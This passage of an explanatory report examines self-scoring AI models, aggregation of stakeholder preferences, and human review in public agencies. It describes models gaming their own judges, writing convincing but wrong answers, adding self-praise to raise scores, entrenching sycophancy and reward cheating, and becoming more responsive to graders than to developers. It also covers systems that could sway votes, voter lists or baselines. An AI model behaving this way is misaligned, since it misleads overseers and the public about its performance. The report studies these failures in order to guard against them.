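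At 72.1% agreement, the faulty verdicts caused a drop of only half a point in the round where they occurred. Almost all of the decline came later, and only in the version whose judge kept learning. This is good evidence of a self-reinforcing feedback loop, because the two versions differed only in the judge.

The training in this experiment adjusted only the answers, so the judge deteriorated as a side effect. Zhu and colleagues prove that an update based on wrong verdicts can make the same parameters worse at judging, which produces more wrong verdicts in the next round. Their proof covers a single step and does not establish when the errors must keep growing over many steps.

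The decline also occurred without artificial errors in a smaller model from the same family, Llama-3.2-3B. It started with almost the same answer quality, 88.6%, but its natural agreement with the outside judge was 71.8%. After three ordinary rounds, only 45.4% of its answers were good. An official who had checked only answer quality beforehand would have expected the two models to do about equally well.

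Zhu and colleagues tested a compromise between freezing the judge and letting it change freely during training. They estimated which parameter changes would alter the model's verdicts and removed half of that part of each update. The small model then finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below its starting point.

### When self-scoring does improve a model

A model can learn from its own scores. Llama-3.1-8B improved when nobody tampered with its verdicts, and in the same study Qwen3-4B raised its score on a test of general knowledge from 62.4% to 69.6% in three rounds, with initial agreement of 89.4%. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a variant of self-rewarding that takes its good and bad examples from different versions of the model outperformed both plain self-rewarding and ordinary training on examples.

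Improvement depends mainly on high initial agreement, but no single threshold applies in every case. Qwen3-4B also improved slightly on a reasoning test where agreement began at 78.5%, while the Llama model did not improve on safety questions at that level. Only about a third of Qwen's answers on the reasoning test were correct at the start, so a model can be poor at a task and still judge its attempts well enough to improve.

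A judge can also reach high agreement without telling good answers from bad. When 89.9% of Llama's answers were good, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the outside judge 89.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the real judge. But a model can't learn from constant approval. The small model may have ended up approving nearly everything. Its final answer quality was 45.4% and its agreement 44.4%, and the two numbers would be identical if it had approved every answer.

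A developer should therefore also measure how often the judge approves good answers and how often it approves bad ones. If the judge approves everything, the difference between those rates is zero, however good the answers are.

Checking agreement takes few outside labels. Zhu and colleagues compared a healthy run, which had 91.1% agreement under full evaluation, with a damaged run, which had 74.4%. Estimates from 32 labelled answers had standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points, small enough to tell the runs apart. It takes more labels to place a model within the narrow range where improvement turns to decline. With 256 labels, the standard deviations were below 2 points.

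Even when self-scoring works, an outside judge may work better. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* found that self-judging may lose its advantage when a stronger reward model is available. Similarly, Cohere's larger judges produced bigger gains than its repaired self-judge. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and likewise found that self-improvement has been strongest where formal checks can verify the result and weakest where a model relies on its own assessment.

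### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some methods use no judge and instead reward consistency, on the theory that an answer a model gives repeatedly is more likely to be right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows how this can fail. A small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and earned a reward when its answers agreed with one another. In runs that collapsed, it mostly settled on the same letter for every question. Answering "C" every time earns a perfect score for consistency but would be right only about one time in ten if the correct letters were evenly spread.

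A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented the collapse. In some settings, however, a bonus that could prevent collapse was too small to reverse it. Waiting for clear evidence of failure before adding a safeguard can therefore make the failure harder to fix.

Consistency training can also strengthen faults a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including a form of self-rewarding. They made some models sycophantic, for example, by training them on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the model confirmed it. Many of these models then confirmed wrong answers too.

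| Fault before consistency training | Runs in which training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% of 173 |
| Cheating to obtain a reward | 63% of 175 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples | 72% of 160 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists after training for consistency because it takes much the same form every time. A model can cheat in many different ways, so its cheating answers vary more and the training tends to make cheating less common. This fits their finding that two models of different sizes differed about ten times as much in their cheating answers as in their sycophantic ones.

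The entrenchment also depends on how the model was trained beforehand. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had learned only to predict text, but hardly changed in versions already trained on human preferences. It still increased when an outside reward model replaced the model's self-assessment. A developer who uses any of these methods should correct known faults first and test for them again afterwards.

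### How a frozen judge goes wrong

Freezing a judge stops it from becoming more lenient, but it doesn't correct the mistakes it already makes. In one of Zhu and colleagues' stress tests, the share of good answers from another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round under a frozen judge and had barely recovered two rounds later. Freezing may also slightly lower answer quality when self-judging is going well. Llama's reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% when the judge learned too, although a difference this small in a single run could be chance.

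Worse, a model can learn to write wrong answers that look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on school maths problems, using the models' own verdicts on their answers as the reward. The models had to answer without working through the problem, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge passed 94% of one model's answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, the same as before.

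That could have been leniency, so Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The judge was the same in both tests, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. The later answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

A panel of judges provided limited help. Zhou combined models from three families and accepted an answer only if all three approved. After training, the panel passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before. Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes because they respond to the same signs of plausibility.

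Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one reduced its approval of wrong answers to 1.2%. When Zhou instead told it to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one, it still approved 72% of them. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, so it could have spotted the errors but followed the proposed answer.

Zhou also explains why self-scoring is safer for accurate models. The judge can overstate performance only by passing wrong answers, so the gap between its pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong:

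$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1-\text{accuracy}$$

When Zhou let the models reason step by step on a related set of problems, accuracy before training was 84% and the gap afterwards was about 9 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment. A high-accuracy model can still make serious mistakes, but its judge has fewer wrong answers to reward.

Models can also learn to praise their own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer will respond to a command. During training, a language model scored the predictions, and the predicting model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

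The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on rule-based checks, which flattering language doesn't affect, and by having the judge grade predictable content by exact match. It also hid the model's reasoning from the judge. These measures require knowing the correct output for at least part of the task.

### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn to add praise because training happened to reward it, without any understanding of why it was rewarded. A reward-seeking model instead bases its behaviour on its estimate of what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

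In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They changed the beliefs of two copies of the same model by training each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores the grader, its behaviour shouldn't follow the grader's supposed preference.

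| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On programming tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, while the balance between users and developers changed comparatively little. More training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive specifically to the grader.

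These versions came from a single training run aimed at capabilities and had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The increase also varied between tasks. But the experiment identifies a limit of frozen judges, which give the model a fixed set of preferences to learn. If the model can detect when such a judge is present, good scores are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

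### When one model proposes measures and evaluates them

None of these experiments took place in a public agency, so any conclusion about one is an inference. Suppose a city has a model propose road-safety measures, has the same model evaluate the results a year later, and retrains it on those evaluations. As with the benefits letters, the model's success rate can then rise because it proposes better measures or because it evaluates them more leniently.

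Freezing the evaluator would stop the leniency from growing but wouldn't stop the model from finding measures that only look successful. A junction that averages 10 accidents a year might have 16 in an unlucky year and return to 10 without any intervention. If a sign is installed after the unlucky year and the evaluator only compares accidents before and after, it will attribute the drop of six to the sign. A model trained on those evaluations would learn to put signs wherever the previous year was unusually bad.

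The simplest protection is not to retrain the proposing model on its own evaluations. The evaluations might still be wrong, but their errors couldn't feed into the next round of proposals. If the city wants to learn from evaluations, it should use a separate evaluator, hold it fixed between scheduled reviews, and update it only with independently measured outcomes, such as those from a holdout. Buying the evaluator from another company isn't enough, given how many wrong answers Zhou's panel missed.

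Before it sees the proposer's forecast, the evaluator should also estimate how many accidents would have happened without the measure. This borrows from Zhou's remedy, but it is less certain to work here because a road-safety measure doesn't have one correct answer, as a maths problem does. The city could test the evaluator by including past measures that are known to have failed. If the evaluator approves most of them, a high success rate for new proposals is very weak evidence that they work.

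Checking how well a model judges its own outputs is practical for systems that make thousands of small decisions, such as those that draft letters. Staff could review a few hundred letters after each update, and a program could verify dates and amounts. But a city that adopts 20 road-safety measures a year would need almost 13 years to collect 256 independent evaluations. That is too long to wait to learn whether the model judges its own proposals well, so the city should have someone else evaluate them.

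## Combining stakeholders' preferences

A city that stops a model from judging the model's own proposals has to decide whose judgement to use instead. If it asks residents, they will disagree, so it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's ratings or rankings into one choice. These rules differ in how well they protect minorities and in how many people the model would have to influence to change the result.

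### One vote under five rules

Suppose a city asks 100 people, 60 who live near the main road and 40 who live elsewhere, to rate three bus timetables from 0 to 10. Everyone gives the current timetable 6. Everyone would give a revised timetable 5.5, but promotion in the city's travel app leads 20 people, 12 from near the main road and 8 from elsewhere, to give it 10. An express timetable gets 7 from the 60 people near the main road and 0 from the other 40, who would lose their stop.

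The city could combine the ratings in several ways:

- The mean adds up the ratings and divides by the number of people.
- The median is the rating in the middle when the city lines them up from lowest to highest. With 100 people, it is halfway between the 50th and the 51st.
- The Borda count uses only rankings. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.
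- Maximin picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.
- The Nash product multiplies all the ratings together. The table shows its hundredth root, which ranks the options in the same order and stays on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Rule | Current | Revised, after promotion | Express | Winner | People the app must lift to 10 for "revised" to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6.4 | 4.2 | Revised | 12 |
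| Nash product | 6 | 6.2 | 0 | Revised | 15 |
| Borda count | 120 points | 72 points | 108 points | Current | 34 to 54 |
| Median | 6 | 5.5 | 7 | Express | 50 |
| Maximin | 6 | 5.5 | 0 | Current | 100 |

The mean is the easiest to push up. The revised timetable starts 50 points behind in total, and each person the app wins over adds 4.5. The Nash product gives a little less weight to extreme enthusiasm. If $s$ is the share of people lifted to 10, the revised timetable wins when

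$$5.5^{\,1-s}\cdot 10^{\,s} > 6, \qquad \text{so } s > \frac{\ln(6/5.5)}{\ln(10/5.5)} \approx 0.146$$

The median ignores how enthusiastic people are, so the app has to influence half of them. But the median is more vulnerable than the mean to slight influence on many people. If the app raised 51 people's scores from 5.5 to 6.1, the revised timetable would beat the current one on the median, although its mean would be only 5.8.

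The result of a Borda count depends on which options are listed. With only the current and revised timetables on the list, it is equivalent to a majority vote, and the app needs to change 51 people's rankings. Adding the express timetable lowers this to 34 if the app targets people near the main road, because each of them moves the revised timetable from last place to first, which adds two points to its score. A system that drafts the list of options can therefore affect the result without changing anyone's opinion.

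Maximin looks safest against upward influence, the only kind the table includes, but it is vulnerable to downward influence. If the app persuades a single person to rate the current timetable 5, that timetable's lowest rating falls below 5.5 and the revised timetable wins. The Nash product has the same weakness, since one rating of 0 makes the product 0.

### A floor beneath the median

The express timetable wins on the median although 40 people would lose their bus stop. Its median would be 7 whether those people rated it 0 or 6.9. It loses on the mean here, but it could win with stronger support. If 61 people rated it 10 and 39 rated it 0, its mean would be 6.1 and it would beat the current timetable.

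A city that uses the median therefore also needs a minimum guarantee. It could first rule out any option that more than 10 people rate below 3, and then choose the option with the highest median among the rest. This removes the express timetable, and the current one wins with a median of 6 to 5.5. The app would have to turn 11 people strongly against the current timetable to get it ruled out, whereas under maximin it needed to turn only one.

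The app can also influence a guarantee that depends on ratings. If it persuades 30 of the 40 losers to give the express timetable a 3, that timetable becomes eligible again. A guarantee based on distance is harder to influence, so it would be better to guarantee that every home keeps an hourly bus within 500 metres, checked on a map.

A veto can prevent harms that nobody foresaw when writing the guarantee. For example, a disability council might block a timetable whose connections are too tight for wheelchair users. But vetoes favour whatever already exists, even if it is failing people. The city can limit this by holding the current timetable to the same guarantee and by setting a deadline and defined grounds for the council's vetoes.

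### When people misreport

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Suppose five residents want speed limits of 20, 20, 30, 30 and 40. The mean is 28, but the last resident can raise it to 40 by saying 100 instead of 40. The median is 30 whether that resident says 40 or 100. The median is strategy-proof here because the options lie on a line and everyone prefers limits closer to their own ideal.

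In general, strategy-proofness is much harder to achieve. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a vote has three or more possible winners, people may rank the options in any order, and chance plays no part, then the only strategy-proof rule is to obey one fixed voter. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended this to training on the preferences of $k$ people. Without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare, however much data it has. However, under one existing method that is not strategy-proof, a single dishonest rater could reduce welfare almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cared about.

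These are worst cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues also designed a method that estimates each person's preferences separately and then takes the median of the estimates. The method is approximately strategy-proof if the system can achieve every combination of the features people care about. Quadrupling the number of questions each person answers roughly halves the most anyone can gain by lying.

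Even a perfectly strategy-proof voting rule wouldn't stop the travel app. Strategy-proofness protects a vote from people who lie about their preferences, but the 20 people who rated the revised timetable 10 were giving their honest ratings.

### What preference training does with disagreement

When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, they combine those people's preferences much as a vote does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if developers draw the pairs uniformly at random.

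The reason lies in how the model is fitted. Let $\hat u(a)$ be the reward for answer $a$, $p(a,b)$ the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Leaving aside a small penalty that doesn't affect the order, the best fit satisfies, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b\neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right side measures how often $a$ wins against the other answers, which is its Borda count. The left side is larger for answers with a higher reward, so ranking answers by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

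Before the app's promotion, the current timetable would win all its comparisons with the revised one and 40% of those with the express one, for an average of 70%. The express timetable would win 60% of its comparisons with each rival. A reward model would therefore rank the current timetable first, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the express one. The Borda count protects the minority in this case, but it can also harm a minority in others.

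Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and wastes the others' time, a loss of 1 point each. Mentioning the grant would then raise average welfare by 1.2 points per user but lose 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average welfare from such data, because each comparison records what a person preferred but not by how much.

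Developers can at least find out where people disagree. The same researchers trained a model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. Differences between the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. Developers can treat a drop like this as a warning that a single score is hiding a conflict.

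Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare this can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that a method delivers in the worst case, so 1 is perfect. They assume that people choose the better option more reliably when they prefer it more strongly. If $u(a)$ is a person's welfare from answer $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, that person picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$. When each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

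$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.53 for $\beta=5$ and 5.00 for $\beta=10$. With $\beta=5$, even the best method may deliver only about 39% of the achievable welfare.

The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently. The bus example shows why. With $\beta=5$, people near the main road prefer the express timetable to the current one by only a tenth of the scale, so they choose it 62% of the time. Those who would lose their stop choose it 5% of the time. Overall, it wins 39% of comparisons with the current timetable, so it loses. If everyone always picked their favourite, it would win 60%, and nobody could tell from the data that its opponents care much more than its supporters.

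A method called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. It searches for an answer, or a random mix of answers, to which people don't on average prefer any alternative. When $\beta$ is large, ordinary preference training has, in the worst case, roughly double that distortion or more. The gap can be far wider if the trained chatbot must also stay close to the original, as developers usually require. But Nash learning can still do worse than another method in a particular case. If people always picked their favourite, Nash learning would choose the express timetable, with a mean of 4.2, while the Borda count would keep the current one, with a mean of 6.

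Average welfare can also be high while one group does badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons and checked the results for six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Training on the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, where lower is better, compared with 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. A method that could serve groups differently reduced it to 1.08.

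An agency could use this method for a chatbot, which can give a student and a pensioner different answers. The agency would have to name the groups in advance and give the system data on who belongs to each one. The method is no use for a bus timetable, which has to be the same for everyone.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

An agency that makes thousands of decisions can't hold a vote on each. In virtual democracy, participants judge some sample cases, a model learns each person's preferences from those judgments, and the models' predictions count as votes on new cases.

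*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance and poverty rate. For each donation, the participants' models ranked the recipients, a Borda count combined the rankings, and a dispatcher made the final choice from the top of the list. Participants also decided how much weight each group should have, and gave the most to the charity's staff. Kahng and colleagues argued for the Borda count in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) because it tolerates errors in the predicted rankings better than rules based on who would win each head-to-head vote.

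The weakness of virtual democracy is that it keeps counting votes predicted from people's old judgements after they have changed their minds. Retraining the models on newer judgements would fix that, but if participants have seen the system's choices in the meantime, those judgements may reflect its influence.

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a more general framework. Each stakeholder has a reward function that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A separate model predicts the outcomes of each action, and the framework uses these predictions to calculate each stakeholder's expected score for the action. An aggregation rule then picks an action based on the expected scores. For example, a full loan might score 0.5 for the bank, 0.9 for the applicant and 0.7 for the regulator, while a smaller loan scores 0.6 for all three. Maximin picks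 the smaller loan because its lowest score is higher, and the Nash product picks the full loan because its scores have a larger product. The framework tries several rules on past data and keeps the one that does best on a weighted list of measures, such as accuracy, fairness and profit.

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on two data sets, one on lending and one from a trial of home visits to infants. The stakeholders in the health case were a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent. In the lending case, the system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and borrowers could repay fully, partly or not at all. Choosing by prediction alone tended to be more accurate in this case, while the compromise rules did better on fairness and recommended a wider range of actions. Making the bank and the applicant more self-interested increased the conflict between performance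 and fairness. Better predictions raised accuracy and profit but didn't clearly change how the compromise rules compared.

For these tests, the researchers wrote the reward functions from typical assumptions about each role, added random noise and assumed honest reporting. Because no bank, borrower or parent took part, the tests show that the method works on simulated preferences but not that it represents real stakeholders.

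Choosing the rule by its score also makes weighting the measures a political decision. The framework scales each measure so that the worst rule under test gets 0 and the best gets 1, so adding a poor rule to the list can change which of the others wins. If an agency repeated this selection after every retraining, the system's own results would help determine its voting rule.

### Notes that need support from both sides

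The largest working example of an unusual aggregation rule is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which predicts rater $u$'s verdict on note $n$, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

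$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to call notes helpful and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The model estimates the rater's viewpoint $f_u$ and the note's slant $f_n$ from past ratings alone, without data on party. The term $i_n$ is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't account for. A note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40. The fitting procedure penalises $i_n$ five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

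Suppose there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, $\mu$ is 0.5, nobody is unusually lenient, and the penalties are too small to matter. A partisan note gets 92 helpful ratings from one camp and 8 unhelpful ones from the other. Solving the two equations gives this note a slant of 0.5 and an $i_n$ of 0. If 92% of each camp rates another note helpful, its slant is 0 and its $i_n$ is 0.42, so it appears. Both notes have 92% approval and would have passed the simple 84% threshold that the project used earlier.

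In two surveys, the algorithm's notes had the effects its designers intended. In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim it addressed. In an earlier survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that Democrats rated the algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful.

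If a public agency borrowed the rule, one camp couldn't outvote the other. But the camps come from past disagreements, so the rule wouldn't necessarily protect a minority spread across both. If 95% of both camps liked a bus timetable that stranded the remaining 5%, $i_n$ would be 0.45 and the timetable would pass. The rule is also open to organised abuse. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), bad-faith raters could defeat the algorithm when they made up as little as 5% to 20% of all raters, depending on how polarized the others were.

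### AI writers trained on raters' verdicts

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), researchers from X and several universities proposed that language models should write notes and learn from the community's ratings, while only people decide which notes appear. They warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters but are inaccurate.

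X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which their team at SpaceXAI built. It includes a version of the Grok model trained on what raters had found helpful. Another model predicts whether each draft will succeed, and the system discards the weak ones. After submitting a note, the system deletes it if the early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters approved for display, while using 22% of all ratings. By September, all writers together were getting 86% more notes approved each day than before AI writers were admitted. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no note proposed by a person.

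Much of this is a gain, since many misleading posts would otherwise have had no note. But the AI writer learns from raters' verdicts, filters its drafts by predicted verdicts and is evaluated by verdicts too, and none of these measures how many of its notes are true. Miller and colleagues cite Allen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers. X could check for helpfulness hacking by having independent fact-checkers verify a random sample of AI notes every month. One important safeguard in the design is that the judges are people, whom the training doesn't update.

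In the field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters approved a smaller share of AI-written notes than human-written ones (13% vs. 18%), but also rejected a smaller share (1.1% vs. 4.1%). The AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowered their chances of approval.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.1% of AI notes won approval in early 2026, compared with 9.0% of human ones. The paper mainly examines a newer format in which a model drafts a note and volunteers suggest changes. Revision made these notes more helpful, but only 1.8% of them won approval, partly because few people rated them. The volunteers were more polarized than other raters, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves.

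The revising model adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source, 4% of those that objected to any use of AI and 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. That filter is sensible for factual notes, but if a city used the same process to draft a housing policy, it would exclude most of what residents had come to say.

### People who are missing from the count

Every rule so far assumes that the people who answer are the people affected. City complaint lines show how far these groups can differ. A fallen tree that nobody reports looks the same in the data as no fallen tree, so a city can't tell from the number of complaints whether a district has few problems or few people who report them.

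In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024) used duplicate complaints to separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. Once someone has reported a problem with a tree, the city knows it exists, so the rate at which other residents report it shows how readily people in that district complain. Using more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, they found large differences in reporting between neighbourhoods and along socioeconomic lines.

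Suppose each of two districts has 100 fallen trees, and each tree blocks the path for a week before a routine patrol finds it. If residents report a problem at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a week, the chance that the city hears about it within the week is

$$1-e^{-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$ in the first district and $0.25$ in the second, the city hears about 63 trees in the first and 22 in the second. It can estimate both rates from the duplicate reports. Dividing each count by the share of trees reported at that rate, 0.63 and 0.22, gives 100 trees in each district. Like the weighting of police records, this method fails where there are no reports. It also assumes that people are just as willing to report a problem after a neighbour has reported it.

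Missing responses can change the result of a vote as well as a complaint count. Suppose everyone near the main road rates the express timetable, but only 8 of the 40 people who would lose their stop do. Its mean rating rises from 4.2 to 6.2, and it beats the current timetable. The city can bring the mean back to 4.2 by counting each of those 8 ratings five times, but only if it knows how many people didn't respond and the 8 are typical of the 40.

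Many affected people never get the chance to state their preferences. A survey in a travel app leaves out people who don't have a smartphone or have stopped taking the bus. Ratings of a benefits chatbot omit claimants who couldn't get past the first screen. A random sample from the population register reaches more of these people, especially if the city pays them for their time and also asks by post and in person. Registers still miss some homeless people and recent migrants, and children can't speak for themselves in a survey. The city can appoint someone to represent these groups, and the minimum guarantee should cover them even if no one speaks for them.

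### Setting the terms of the vote outside the loop

A system can also learn whose opinions to count. The original Community Notes algorithm gave each note a provisional verdict, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of those verdicts. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters. The designers wanted to exclude careless and malicious raters, and they tested only ratings that people had made before they could see the result. Even so, the algorithm selected which raters to count partly by whether they agreed with its own provisional verdicts.

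Such a filter could do serious harm in the bus vote. Based on the median, the city provisionally approves the express timetable. If it then drops everyone who disagreed, it removes the 40 people who would lose their stop, the mean rises from 4.2 to 7, and no objections remain on record.

The system therefore must not be able to change who votes, just as it must not be able to choose the panel in riggable learning. It must not be able to change the weights either. If it learns to give more weight to people who respond quickly or whose ratings are easy to predict, it may give the most weight to people it has already influenced. Participants at 412 Food Rescue chose the weights openly and could have argued about them, although the weights weren't neutral. A city council can likewise publish the weights before the vote and change them only on a fixed date.

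The baseline matters just as much and is easier to overlook. Suppose the system also runs the current buses and lets them get slightly worse, so that everyone's rating of them falls from 6 to 5.4. The revised timetable now beats the current service under all five rules, though nobody likes it any better than before. The city can guard against this by taking its baseline ratings from before the system took over, or from a district the system doesn't run.

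The Nash product depends on a baseline even when nobody's opinion of the current service changes, because economists usually multiply people's gains over what they would get without an agreement, not their raw ratings. A system that could choose this fallback could often choose the winner. If the fallback is worth 0, the app has to raise 15 people's ratings to 10 for the revised timetable to win. If it's worth 5, the app has to raise 31 people's ratings to 10. If the fallback is the current timetable, the revised one can't win as long as anyone rates it below 6.

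### When most ratings have already shifted

All these precautions fail once the system has changed most people's ratings. Suppose the app raises 60 people's ratings of the revised timetable from 5.5 to 6.5. The revised timetable now has a median of 6.5, a mean of 6.1 and a Nash score just under 6.1, and it beats the current timetable by 60 votes to 40. It still loses under maximin, but it would win there too if the app raised everyone's rating by 0.6.

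A better rule can't solve this because its only input is the ratings, and, as with the street closure, ratings alone can't show whether experience or persuasion changed people's minds. The city needs evidence from outside the vote, such as ratings from districts where the app didn't promote the timetable and records of how long people waited for a bus.

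## Human review, appeals and legal duties

Evidence from outside a system helps only if someone can act on it. In most public agencies, that person is a caseworker or officer who sees the model's recommendation and may overrule it. Vendors and lawmakers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop" and present it as the main protection against a faulty model. But if an agency retrains its model on these reviewers' decisions, the reviewers become part of the feedback loop.

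### When agreement is mostly deference

Suppose reviewers at a benefits office accept the model's recommendation without examining the case 70% of the time. In the other 30% they form their own view, which matches the model's 60% of the time. If $d$ is the share of cases in which they defer and $q$ is how often they agree when they judge for themselves, the recorded agreement is

$$A = d + (1-d)\,q = 0.70 + 0.30\times 0.60 = 0.88$$

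A manager might take the 88% as proof that the model is accurate, but 70 of those 88 points are deference.

Retraining builds the mistake into the next model. If we generously assume that reviewers are right whenever they examine a case, and that they defer regardless of whether the model is right, the model is right in 60 of every 100 cases.

| | Cases | Model right | Model wrong | What the office records |
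|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer defers | 70 | 42 | 28 | 70 agreements |
| Reviewer examines the case | 30 | 18 | 12 | 18 agreements, 12 corrections |

The next model learns from 72 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. If it reproduces them perfectly, it scores 100% on the office's own data but is right only 72% of the time. The 12 corrections improved the labels, but the 28 uncorrected errors now look like decisions that a person confirmed.

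A good score may also make reviewers trust the model more, which raises the next score. Suppose the office never retrains the model, but each year its staff defer to it in the same share of cases as they agreed with it the year before. Recorded disagreement then falls from 12% to 4.8% to 1.9%, although staff would still disagree with 40% of the recommendations if they examined every case.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that a deployed decision system has no loop for a person to be in, because its decisions don't normally flow back to the source of its information. That is true of a model that never changes, but retraining a model on reviewers' decisions creates the return path they say is missing.

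### Doubts about human oversight

The best-known critique is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. He wrote that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson et al.). He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

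Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Combining them made performance worse when the AI was better than the people and improved it when it wasn't. Adding a reviewer to an accurate model can therefore make decisions worse, though a caseworker using the model could still do better than one working without it.

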